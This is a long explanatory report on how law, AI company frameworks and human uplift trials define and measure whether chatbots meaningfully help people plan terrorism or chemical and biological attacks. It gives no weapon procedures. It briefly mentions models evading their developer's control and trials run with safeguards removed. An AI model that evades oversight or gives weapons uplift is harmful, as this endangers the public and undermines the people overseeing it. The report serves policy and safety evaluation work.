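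Hall thinks section 58 can apply to instructions a user gets from a chatbot, as it would to a page from a manual. Since 2019 the section has also covered viewing such material online, though Hall doubts that every conversation with a chatbot would count. The training offenses fit less well, because they assume a human trainer. In Hall's view, someone who uses a general chatbot to learn terrorist methods is teaching himself, much as he might from a book. If someone adapts a model to teach those methods and distributes it, that person is providing the training.

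The same lesson could therefore count as criminal training when a person gives it but not when a chatbot does. The student would rarely escape liability as a result, since anyone who uses a chatbot intending to commit terrorism is already guilty of preparing for it. Hall considers the law adequate where prosecutors can prove intent. The harder case is a person who learns a dangerous skill in conversation, keeps no instructions and reveals no plan. Hall expects that chatbots may reduce section 58 prosecutions as people stop keeping manuals. Such prosecutions were already uncommon. In 2024, only 8 of the 86 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offenses in England and Wales faced a terrorist manual charge as their main offense.

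### What instructions leave out

The practical question underlying these laws is how much a person can do with instructions alone. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words. In his best-known example, cyclists can balance without being able to state the physics, and memorizing the physics is not enough to learn to ride.

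In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded using written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser.

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied this idea to biological weapons. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel criticized American analysts for concentrating on materials, equipment and published papers and neglecting how people learn to use them. One of her examples was a New York laboratory's synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which many commentators took as a sign that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel found that the team had relied on skills developed over years of working together, and that one part of the process was unreliable even when experienced people did it.

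Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compared several government bioweapons programs with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. When Soviet officials set up anthrax production at a new plant in Kazakhstan, they had written procedures from an older site, but they also needed experienced staff from elsewhere and years of further work. Aum had money, equipment and trained scientists, but never produced an effective biological weapon.

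This history is good evidence that documents were not enough for these groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself emphasized that secrecy and bad management also held them back, so it is less clear how much of their trouble came from missing know-how. None of them had an adviser who could answer technical questions at any hour.

The argument that chatbots lower the barrier rests mostly on their ability to troubleshoot. When an apprentice's repair fails, a bicycle mechanic looks at the gear, asks what the apprentice changed, suggests one adjustment and checks the result. A book cannot do this because its author doesn't know which mistake the reader made. A chatbot can do much the same as the mechanic if the user describes the problem or sends a photograph. Hall told LBC that AI is "brilliant at explaining things" and will talk a person through the steps of a problem.

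How much unwritten knowledge a chatbot can supply depends on why the knowledge was never written down, a question Collins took up in later work. Some is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it or because somebody wanted to keep it secret. For example, a mechanic may know to check for a bent part before touching the adjusting screws, and could easily say so if asked. A chatbot may be able to supply a lot of this kind of knowledge. It can help much less with physical skills, such as feeling that a bolt is about to strip. Other knowledge comes from working among experts, who learn from each other which results to trust.

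A beginner also has to notice what went wrong before asking about it, and may not recognize bad advice. Chemical weapons specialists told LBC that a chatbot can make it easier to learn how to produce certain agents without giving the user the skill or competence to cause harm. The histories cannot show how much of the barrier was just knowledge that nobody had written down, because the people they describe worked without a chatbot. Laboratory trials with novices test this more directly.

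### What a written test misses

A written test mostly measures whether people have the right information. Suppose the researcher in the bicycle trial gives all 200 participants both a written exam on gears and the repair task. With the model, 80 of 100 people pass the exam, compared with 60 of 100 using web search, but 20 in each group fix the gear. The relative risk is 1.33 on the exam and 1 on the repair, so the model gave people information that did not help them make the repair. Exam scores could also be identical while 30 people with the model and 20 without it fix the gear, because the model helped them recover from mistakes.

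Some written tests come closer to measuring practical know-how. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers problems that arise in laboratory work and are hard to look up. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. This is strong evidence that a model can give the kind of advice people used to get from an experienced colleague. But the questions describe each problem clearly, whereas a novice at the bench would have to work out what to describe.

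Even a hands-on study can miss the value of troubleshooting if participants get only one attempt. Someone whose first repair fails in the last five minutes has no time to ask why, try a correction and ask again. To measure that value, researchers have to give people enough time and materials to fail more than once, and let them see their results after each attempt.

A follow-up test could distinguish teaching from advice. A week after the first repair, the researcher asks everyone to fix another bicycle with a similar fault, this time without the model. If 30 people from the model group succeed again, compared with 20 from the other group, the model probably taught them something that lasted. If the groups now do equally well, its help was more like advice. The result would not decide a material support case, but it matters for safety because a company can close the account of someone who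 depends on the model's advice, which would not stop someone who has already learned the skill.

### Sorting what a model produces

The table sorts five kinds of output by the legal category each most resembles. No court has classified a chatbot's answers this way, so each comparison is to a person with the required mental state who gives the same help to a recipient the law covers.

| Output | Bicycle example | Closest American category | Closest UK category | How to measure its effect |
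|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The size of a gear cable | General knowledge, or expert advice if it draws on specialized knowledge; usually outside export controls if published | Section 58, if someone records it and it is of practical use to terrorists | Written question |
| Compilation | A sorted folder of repair guides | Property or a service; exempt from sanctions if it already existed in standard form | Section 58, as with Brown's discs | Timed search task |
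| Explanation | A lesson on adjusting gears | Training, if designed to impart a specific skill | Section 58 for written instructions; a training offense for a human teacher | Written test followed by a practical one |
| Tailored plan | Steps for this bicycle, using the tools in the user's garage | Expert advice; probably bespoke under sanctions law | Section 58 for the document; preparing terrorism, if the helper intends that | Carrying out the plan on a safe task |
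| Troubleshooting | Advice on why the gear still slips | Expert advice, and training if it is meant to teach | A training offense for a human teacher; section 58 for any instructions the user keeps | Hands-on work with repeated attempts |

The rows are not ranked by danger, because an expert who lacks one fact may gain more from it than a beginner would from a whole course. A single conversation can include all five, so a researcher would have to classify individual answers rather than whole conversations.

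The baseline affects measured uplift differently across the rows. People with web search can find most published facts and, with more effort, assemble a compilation, so a model will often show little uplift on either. But no existing web page discusses the user's own failed attempt. The nearest substitute is an online forum, which works well for an ordinary problem such as a bicycle repair, but someone building a weapon would have to describe the problem to strangers, any of whom might call the police.

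## How do AI laws and company frameworks define help that matters?

Courts usually judge help after someone has misused it. Three American states, the European Union and AI companies have instead tried to define in advance what help makes a model dangerous. The three states use the same definition, which compares a model's output with what people can find without AI only when the output is information. Company definitions differ in whose abilities they consider and what they compare the model with, and they mostly describe the amount of help with words like "significant" and "material".

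### What California asks developers to assess

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk". They must also summarize the results of those assessments when they release a new model.

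The legislature did not set the thresholds itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch" because developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what a company must examine and report, but not whether it must compensate the victims of an attack.

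A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

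Each of these phrases calls for different evidence. Whether a risk is foreseeable depends on what the developer could have predicted, so test results, threat reports and staff warnings are all relevant. Whether it is material depends on its size, which an uplift study can only partly estimate because it also depends on how many people try. Suppose 20 people a year try to build a weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success using web search. A model that raises everyone's chance by half (a relative risk of 1.5) raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from about 0.2% to 0.3%. If 2,000 people try, the same model raises it from about 18% to 26%. The second increase looks material, but the first is debatable, and the law sets no numerical threshold.

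"Materially contribute" is weaker than "cause". In *Burrage*, the heroin case, Justice Scalia noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test than but-for causation. California's legislature chose the looser verb, so a model could probably meet this standard even if the attack might have happened without it. "Materially" presumably excludes trivial help, as California's standard jury instruction on causation excludes "remote or trivial" factors. An uplift study fits this standard better than it fits the doubling rule in toxic-injury cases, because a relative risk of 1.5, or a large time saving, could be a material contribution without making the model the probable cause.

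"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of what the model provides, which a benchmark can assess directly. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems, which was evidence of expert-level advice even though no novice had tried to use it. A model can also meet one requirement without the other. It might give expert-level answers that beginners cannot follow, and so contribute nothing. Or it might give simple hints that raise beginners' success rate from 1% to 3%, a relative risk of 3, but a developer could argue that simple hints are not expert-level. A company that wants to know whether its model meets the whole definition needs evidence on both requirements.

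The definition treats cyberattacks differently, covering them only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who uses a chatbot as a skilled assistant could do a billion dollars of damage without meeting the cyberattack clause. People directed the work in Aguirre and colleagues' hacking trial, so it measured a kind of help that the definition mostly leaves out. A test in which the model attempts the attack alone would be more relevant.

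### The exception for public information

The law excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the public can get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model of any size trained on broad data, so a small free chatbot counts as one.

The legislature therefore based the exception on a comparison with sources other than AI, such as libraries and websites. A company cannot invoke the exception by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

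The law doesn't settle whether the exception covers AI output that has been posted on the web, and this will matter more as AI-written pages multiply. Suppose someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum. The forum is not a foundation model, so on a literal reading the information is now public and the exception applies to every later model that repeats it. One could also argue that the forum is only passing on what came from a foundation model, so the exception doesn't apply.

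The exception also refers only to information, whereas the clause on weapons refers to assistance. A developer could argue that a chatbot's assistance counts as information because it is all text, but the exception would still not cover an answer that is unavailable elsewhere in a similar form. For example, a user might send a photograph and ask why a repair failed. If no website has described that problem, the answer is not available in a similar form, even if every fact in it is public.

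Compilations and explanations are harder to classify. The exception should apply if a model gives the size of a bicycle's gear cable or rewords one published repair guide. But if it combines facts from 40 scattered pages into a single ordered plan, that plan is not public, even though each fact in it is. Similarly, rewriting a difficult public paper for a beginner produces an explanation that was not already public. Terence Brown's discs raised a similar problem.

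The narrower reading of the exception is better. If it were enough for each fact to be public somewhere, the words "in a substantially similar form" would add almost nothing. The committee's analysis, written about a version of the bill that already contained the exception, also supports this reading. It contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information, with a frontier model that can "synthesize that information and guide a user". But a committee analysis is not law, and a court could still decide that an orderly summary of public facts is similar enough to its sources.

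The direct way to test the exception is to have someone search for a close match to the model's answer without using AI. An uplift study tests it indirectly, by comparing people who use the model with people who use web search. If both groups do equally well, the information was probably accessible without the model. If the model group does better, the study alone cannot establish whether the model supplied something unavailable elsewhere or only saved people an hour of searching for an existing page.

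### What changed after SB 1047

SB 53 followed a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. That bill, SB 1047, went through two quite different definitions of relevant help. The March 2024 version was concerned with "hazardous capability", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). A model had such a capability if it could help someone cause a listed harm that would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without access to a covered model, meaning one of the powerful models the bill regulated.

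This is close to a definition of uplift, since it specifies a comparison and is based on how much difference the model makes. It also put the burden on the developer, which had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, and had to certify that decision under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not exclude the possibility had to adopt safeguards. A small trial with no significant result would have been poor support for such a certificate.

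By August the wording had changed. As passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, including mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks. "Enable" suggests that the model made the harm possible, while a contribution, the test in SB 53, can be one part among many. SB 53's causal test is therefore arguably easier to meet, although its duties are much lighter. SB 1047 also covered a model that gave a person "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which SB 53's clause on unsupervised conduct does not cover.

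SB 1047 also had an exception for public information, but its wording differed from SB 53's. It applied if an "ordinary person" could reasonably get the information from sources other than a covered model. The bill covered only models that were expensive to train or adapt, so a developer could have cited a smaller, cheaper AI model as the other source. SB 53 prevents this by excluding all foundation models as sources.

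The second change favors developers. As *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out during the debate over the bill, a company could still have been liable for supplying public information that an ordinary person could not have reached, such as a method in an obscure specialist journal. SB 53 dropped the reference to an ordinary person, so the exception might now cover that method if the model repeats it in much the same form. For someone without training, most of the model's help might be in finding and recognizing the right paper.

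In his veto message for SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The expert group he then appointed recommended that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The exception in SB 53 fits that advice, but legislators added it in late amendments that the Assembly committee describes as a response to opponents' concerns. Other changes removed mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

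### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the state's approach at first differed markedly from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that both laws now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

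The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats "expert-level assistance", "materially contribute" and the exception for public information. Some surrounding provisions differ in ways that could affect how people use the definition. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach them. The law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, which may allow the argument that a rival model would have given the same help. New York's new oversight office can make rules to implement the law, so it may be able to clarify some of the vaguer terms before any court does.

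Illinois followed in 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose definition matches California's almost word for word, including the exception. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not need a framework until 2028. From then on they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

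An Illinois auditor will have access to unredacted versions of what the company publishes and to other materials needed for the audit. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which includes following its framework. If a company promised to run an uplift study with a web-search baseline and ran one in which every participant had a chatbot, an auditor should notice. But if the company only promised to look for "significant" uplift, the auditor has no legal standard for how much uplift is significant.

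The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, used the older phrase "caused or materially enabled" instead of the shared wording, and counted only harm involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Three states have now adopted the shared wording, so a ruling in one could influence the other two, though it would not bind them.

Congress could replace all three laws. The frontier-model provisions of a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state definition, or something near it, could therefore survive in federal law. The draft would also override many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm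 than good because its preemption is so sweeping.

Senators were negotiating a different bill in September 2026. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell what kind or amount of help would make a model unsafe. That definition would matter far more in this bill than in SB 53, because it could decide whether a company may release a model at all.

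### Lower barriers in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to consider the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve.

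The first half of that description concerns people who could not otherwise take part, so a trial with novices is good evidence for it. The second half also covers a capable group that uses a model to cause greater harm. A novice trial provides almost no evidence about that group, and suitable experts would be hard to recruit in large numbers. The Code uses much the same language about cyberattacks and does not require the model to act unsupervised. Help for a human hacker therefore counts in Europe, though it mostly falls outside the American definition.

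The Code lists human uplift studies among the methods a company can use to evaluate a model. It has no counterpart to California's exception for public information, but "lowering" a barrier still implies a comparison with a baseline, which the Code does not specify. A company could compare its model with web search or with other chatbots, and the comparison with chatbots would often show a smaller effect. The Code also does not quantify "significantly", but it calls for signatories to define their own measurable risk tiers, so they have to make the word more precise.

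### What the companies promise to look for

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Those laws let companies choose their own thresholds, so company documents contain much of the practical definition of relevant help. The table compares five companies' thresholds for biological or similar weapons. Companies revise these documents often, so each row gives the year of the wording.

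| Company and year | Whose ability | Compared with what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift" that would let the person reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance that enables the person to create a known threat |
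| Anthropic, 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | The threshold names no baseline | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | The threshold names no baseline | Enough uplift to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Meta, 2025 | Varies by scenario, and includes people with low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources | "Significant uplift" for high risk; "uniquely enable" for critical risk |

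Amazon's wording is the closest to SB 53's, though its phrase "expert-level, interactive instruction" covers troubleshooting more clearly than the statute does. Its baseline is also wider, because "publicly available research or tools" could include other companies' chatbots. Amazon's model would show little uplift over a free chatbot that is nearly as good, even if both were far more useful than web search. SB 53's exception would not let Amazon treat information as public merely because the free chatbot provides it.

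OpenAI's choice of 2021 avoids this problem, since ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022. It also keeps the baseline from rising with every new model, so a series of small gains would still add up. However, researchers cannot give volunteers the internet of 2021. Even if they keep AI tools away from the comparison group, its members will still find pages written since then. OpenAI's baseline also differs slightly from California's, which would treat a paper published last month as public information.

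Meta's critical threshold is the hardest to reach. "Uniquely enable" sounds like but-for causation, whereas "significantly help" can describe a model that makes an already possible attack easier. If a model raised novices' success rate from 2% to 6%, Anthropic could reasonably call that significant help, and it might count as a material contribution under SB 53. Meta could reply that 2% of novices succeeded without the model, so it did not uniquely enable anything. Meta's lower threshold, for significant uplift, might still apply.

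Google DeepMind's wording requires a different calculation, because expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Evaluators have to combine a trial's success rate with estimates of how many people would try an attack and what they could achieve. This approach is the closest of the five to "foreseeable and material risk". It also means two evaluators could accept the same trial result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

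None of these phrases includes a number. As of December 2025, Amazon had set no numerical threshold for "material uplift", so its evaluators had to decide case by case how large a difference was enough. Amazon has since developed a numerical test. There are reasonable arguments against setting a number too early. The same relative risk can describe a tiny gain or a large one, and a small trial may not show whether a model has passed the threshold.

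But the new state laws give companies another reason to leave their thresholds vague. California, New York and Illinois all penalize large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. A company that promised extra safeguards at a relative risk of 2, measured against web search, would break that promise if its study found 2.3 and it did nothing. A company that promised to act on "significant" uplift could decide that the same result was not significant. California requires companies to explain material changes to a framework within 30 days, which makes it harder to lower a standard quietly, but a company can still set a vague standard from the start.

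## What have uplift studies found, and which legal questions do they answer?

In the largest studies of biology tasks, novices who used a model answered questions far more accurately than those who didn't, but they did not clearly do better in a laboratory. Nearly all the uplift studies measure how much a model helps beyond web search. Few test practical skill, and none measures how closely the help fits a particular crime.

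### Plans on paper

The early trials asked people to plan a biological attack and compared the plans. RAND, an American research organization, published one in 2024 that randomly assigned 15 teams to use either web search alone or web search plus a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI's trial the same year compared web search alone with web search plus GPT-4 among 50 experts and 50 students. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which reviews earlier trials, the uplift was at most mild and not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Both trials addressed how much a model helps and whether that help is available elsewhere, but only for models that are now more than three years old.

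In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, by contrast, participants using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's. Plans written with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared.

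The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of scores, not of success rates, so it cannot be treated as a relative risk that passes the doubling test. A plan that scores 50 points instead of 20 is not 2.5 times as likely to work, since it may still lack a step the attack requires. The groups were also so small that one or two unusually good plans could have changed the average a lot. The trial is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans than they could with the internet, but it does not show whether anyone could have carried those plans out.

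The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The research group Epoch AI thought the decision largely justified, although it found no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that the tests miss physical obstacles and that answering skeptics will probably take hands-on trials. Supporting the decision is compatible with finding the evidence weak, because a company can reasonably take a precaution on evidence that would not prove causation in court.

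In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model) described a trial whose participants had far more training. They were PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defense, and they had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a known virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

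Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the control group's. But the best of them still had two, so nobody in any group wrote a protocol that would have worked. Under a but-for test of success, the model made no difference in this sample. However, the Mythos group had only 12 people, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%. The drop in errors would count for more under accomplice law, which requires only that help make a crime easier.

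Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was stricter than either legal test. The group with the model had to average fewer than 1.8 critical failures, however badly the control group did. Because this threshold measures the quality of the protocols, a model could help a great deal without meeting it. According to the card, Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This has the same drawback as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because the control group used the current internet.

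Working alone with extra software tools, the model wrote protocols that averaged 4.0 critical failures across five runs. Biologists who used the model averaged slightly more, so they may have added little.

In a second trial for the same card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. External experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The card mentions no control group for that trial, so "uplifted" was the experts' estimate of what the model had added. They might well be right, but their estimate relied on opinion rather than a measurement of how the biologists would have done without the model.

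Five months later, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgment is close to the wording of the company's safety threshold. But Anthropic drew it from a range of tests, and the card gives no single success rate that a court could turn into a probability of causation.

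### Answers on a screen

The clearest evidence of large uplift comes from tasks that people can finish at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to coding problems. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without models. Everyone could search the web, but the control condition excluded AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

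Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues misdescribe this odds ratio as 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the description. The ratio of the accuracy rates, equivalent to a relative risk, is about 3.4. Both ratios are well above 2, so the model was probably the but-for cause of a typical correct answer, though that is far from being the cause of an attack.

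One set of tasks was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 had outscored expert virologists. Novices with models scored 27.7% on it, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts who had web search but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score may understate what they could do with more time. Still, the novices obtained usable answers to questions about laboratory problems, which are closer to know-how than answers to factual questions.

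On another set, a long virology design problem, the models gave no advantage. Participants scored 58.2% in the control condition and 53.4% in the model condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given every participant the scientific paper that documented the method, so nobody had to find it.

That would matter to whether the information was available elsewhere. If models help mainly by finding the right paper, a developer could argue under California's exception for public information that the information was already public. If the models had still helped people who had the paper, the uplift would more likely have come from explanation or troubleshooting. But this was the study's least reliable task, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer. The result doesn't settle the point, though it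 does suggest a good experiment.

The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. A benchmark of the models alone would therefore have overstated the help these novices received. Courts consider the help a wrongdoer actually used, so the novices' score is the better guide for a past crime. But a determined attacker might learn to rely on the model more, which would make the models' own score relevant.

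Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered misuse, because 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty overcoming them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant whose questions never triggered a refusal would also have had no difficulty to mention.

### Work in the laboratory

Active Site ran the largest hands-on trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used safe materials. They included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

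The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked the control group's access to AI tools and let its members read online forums but not post questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. Staff taught participants safety but not technique, and did not tell them which supplies to use. The people assessing the samples did not know who had used a model.

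The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main result, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method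 after seeing the data.

Other outcomes favored the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Much of this would count as making a task easier under accomplice law, even though the main result gives no sign of higher success.

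A developer could not fairly cite the trial as proof that its model gives no material help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety use equivalence tests, in which they first set the largest effect they would accept as harmless and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. An upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold effect, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of one worth detecting, so the data could support a finding of no dangerous uplift at that threshold. They would not support that finding if the threshold were a doubling, which is the level that matters in toxic-injury cases.

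A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how much a study's findings depend on how it defines success. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a three-day process. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone could try twice.

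| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.33 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

One study thus gives relative risks of 3, 1.33 and 1.5, and the groups are too small for any of these figures to mean much. If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the model's favor about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, including those in the control group, which probably narrowed the difference. The Los Alamos team presented the trial as a pilot and recommended that such studies concentrate on how AI changes what people do. In an earlier version, for instance, a model that could process video kept generating instructions for volunteers to press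 a red button that the equipment didn't have.

### Why the written and hands-on results differ

Zhang's and Hong's trials used models from roughly the same period and a similar baseline, so better models are unlikely to explain the gap between their results. The difference in tasks is a more plausible reason. Zhang's participants only had to answer written problems, while Hong's had to diagnose their own mistakes and correct them by hand.

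Hong and colleagues add that experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks, using technical terms that a novice may not know. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with access to models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Both groups also rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. More than half the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. These results correct the literature on tacit knowledge by showing that some know-how missing from written protocols was already available in free videos.

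The participants' inexperience with AI may also have affected the results. Four in ten people in Hong's model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But those who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

None of this shows that information is unimportant, because a hands-on trial can miss a real improvement in planning. Suppose a project needs a correct plan and then careful manual work. A model raises the chance of a correct plan from 5% to 17%, but only one person in ten can do the manual work, with or without the model. Overall success rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. In groups the size of Hong's, researchers would expect about one success with the model and probably none without it, and they could not distinguish this difference from chance.

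Neither trial covers a whole attack. Hong's participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They also used models from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Amazon's test for "material" uplift

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published a numerical test for "material uplift", a term in Amazon's safety framework. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a study in which 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Amazon excluded complete beginners because they could not act on technical advice, and experts because they could already plan an attack. This suits a framework about people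 who become newly capable of an attack, but the results cannot show whether the model would help an expert.

The study had three groups:

- One group planned an attack using web search, then came back on a second day and revised the plan with the model.
- A control group planned with web search and did not return.
- The last group used the model from the start.

Everyone in a given domain worked from the same invented attacker, target and budget. Experts then scored the plans on accuracy, completeness, likelihood of success and other measures, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

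This design separates help in creating a plan from help in revising one. For creation, Amazon compared the plans people wrote from scratch using the model against all the first-day plans written using web search. For revision, it compared each plan in the first group before and after its author used the model.

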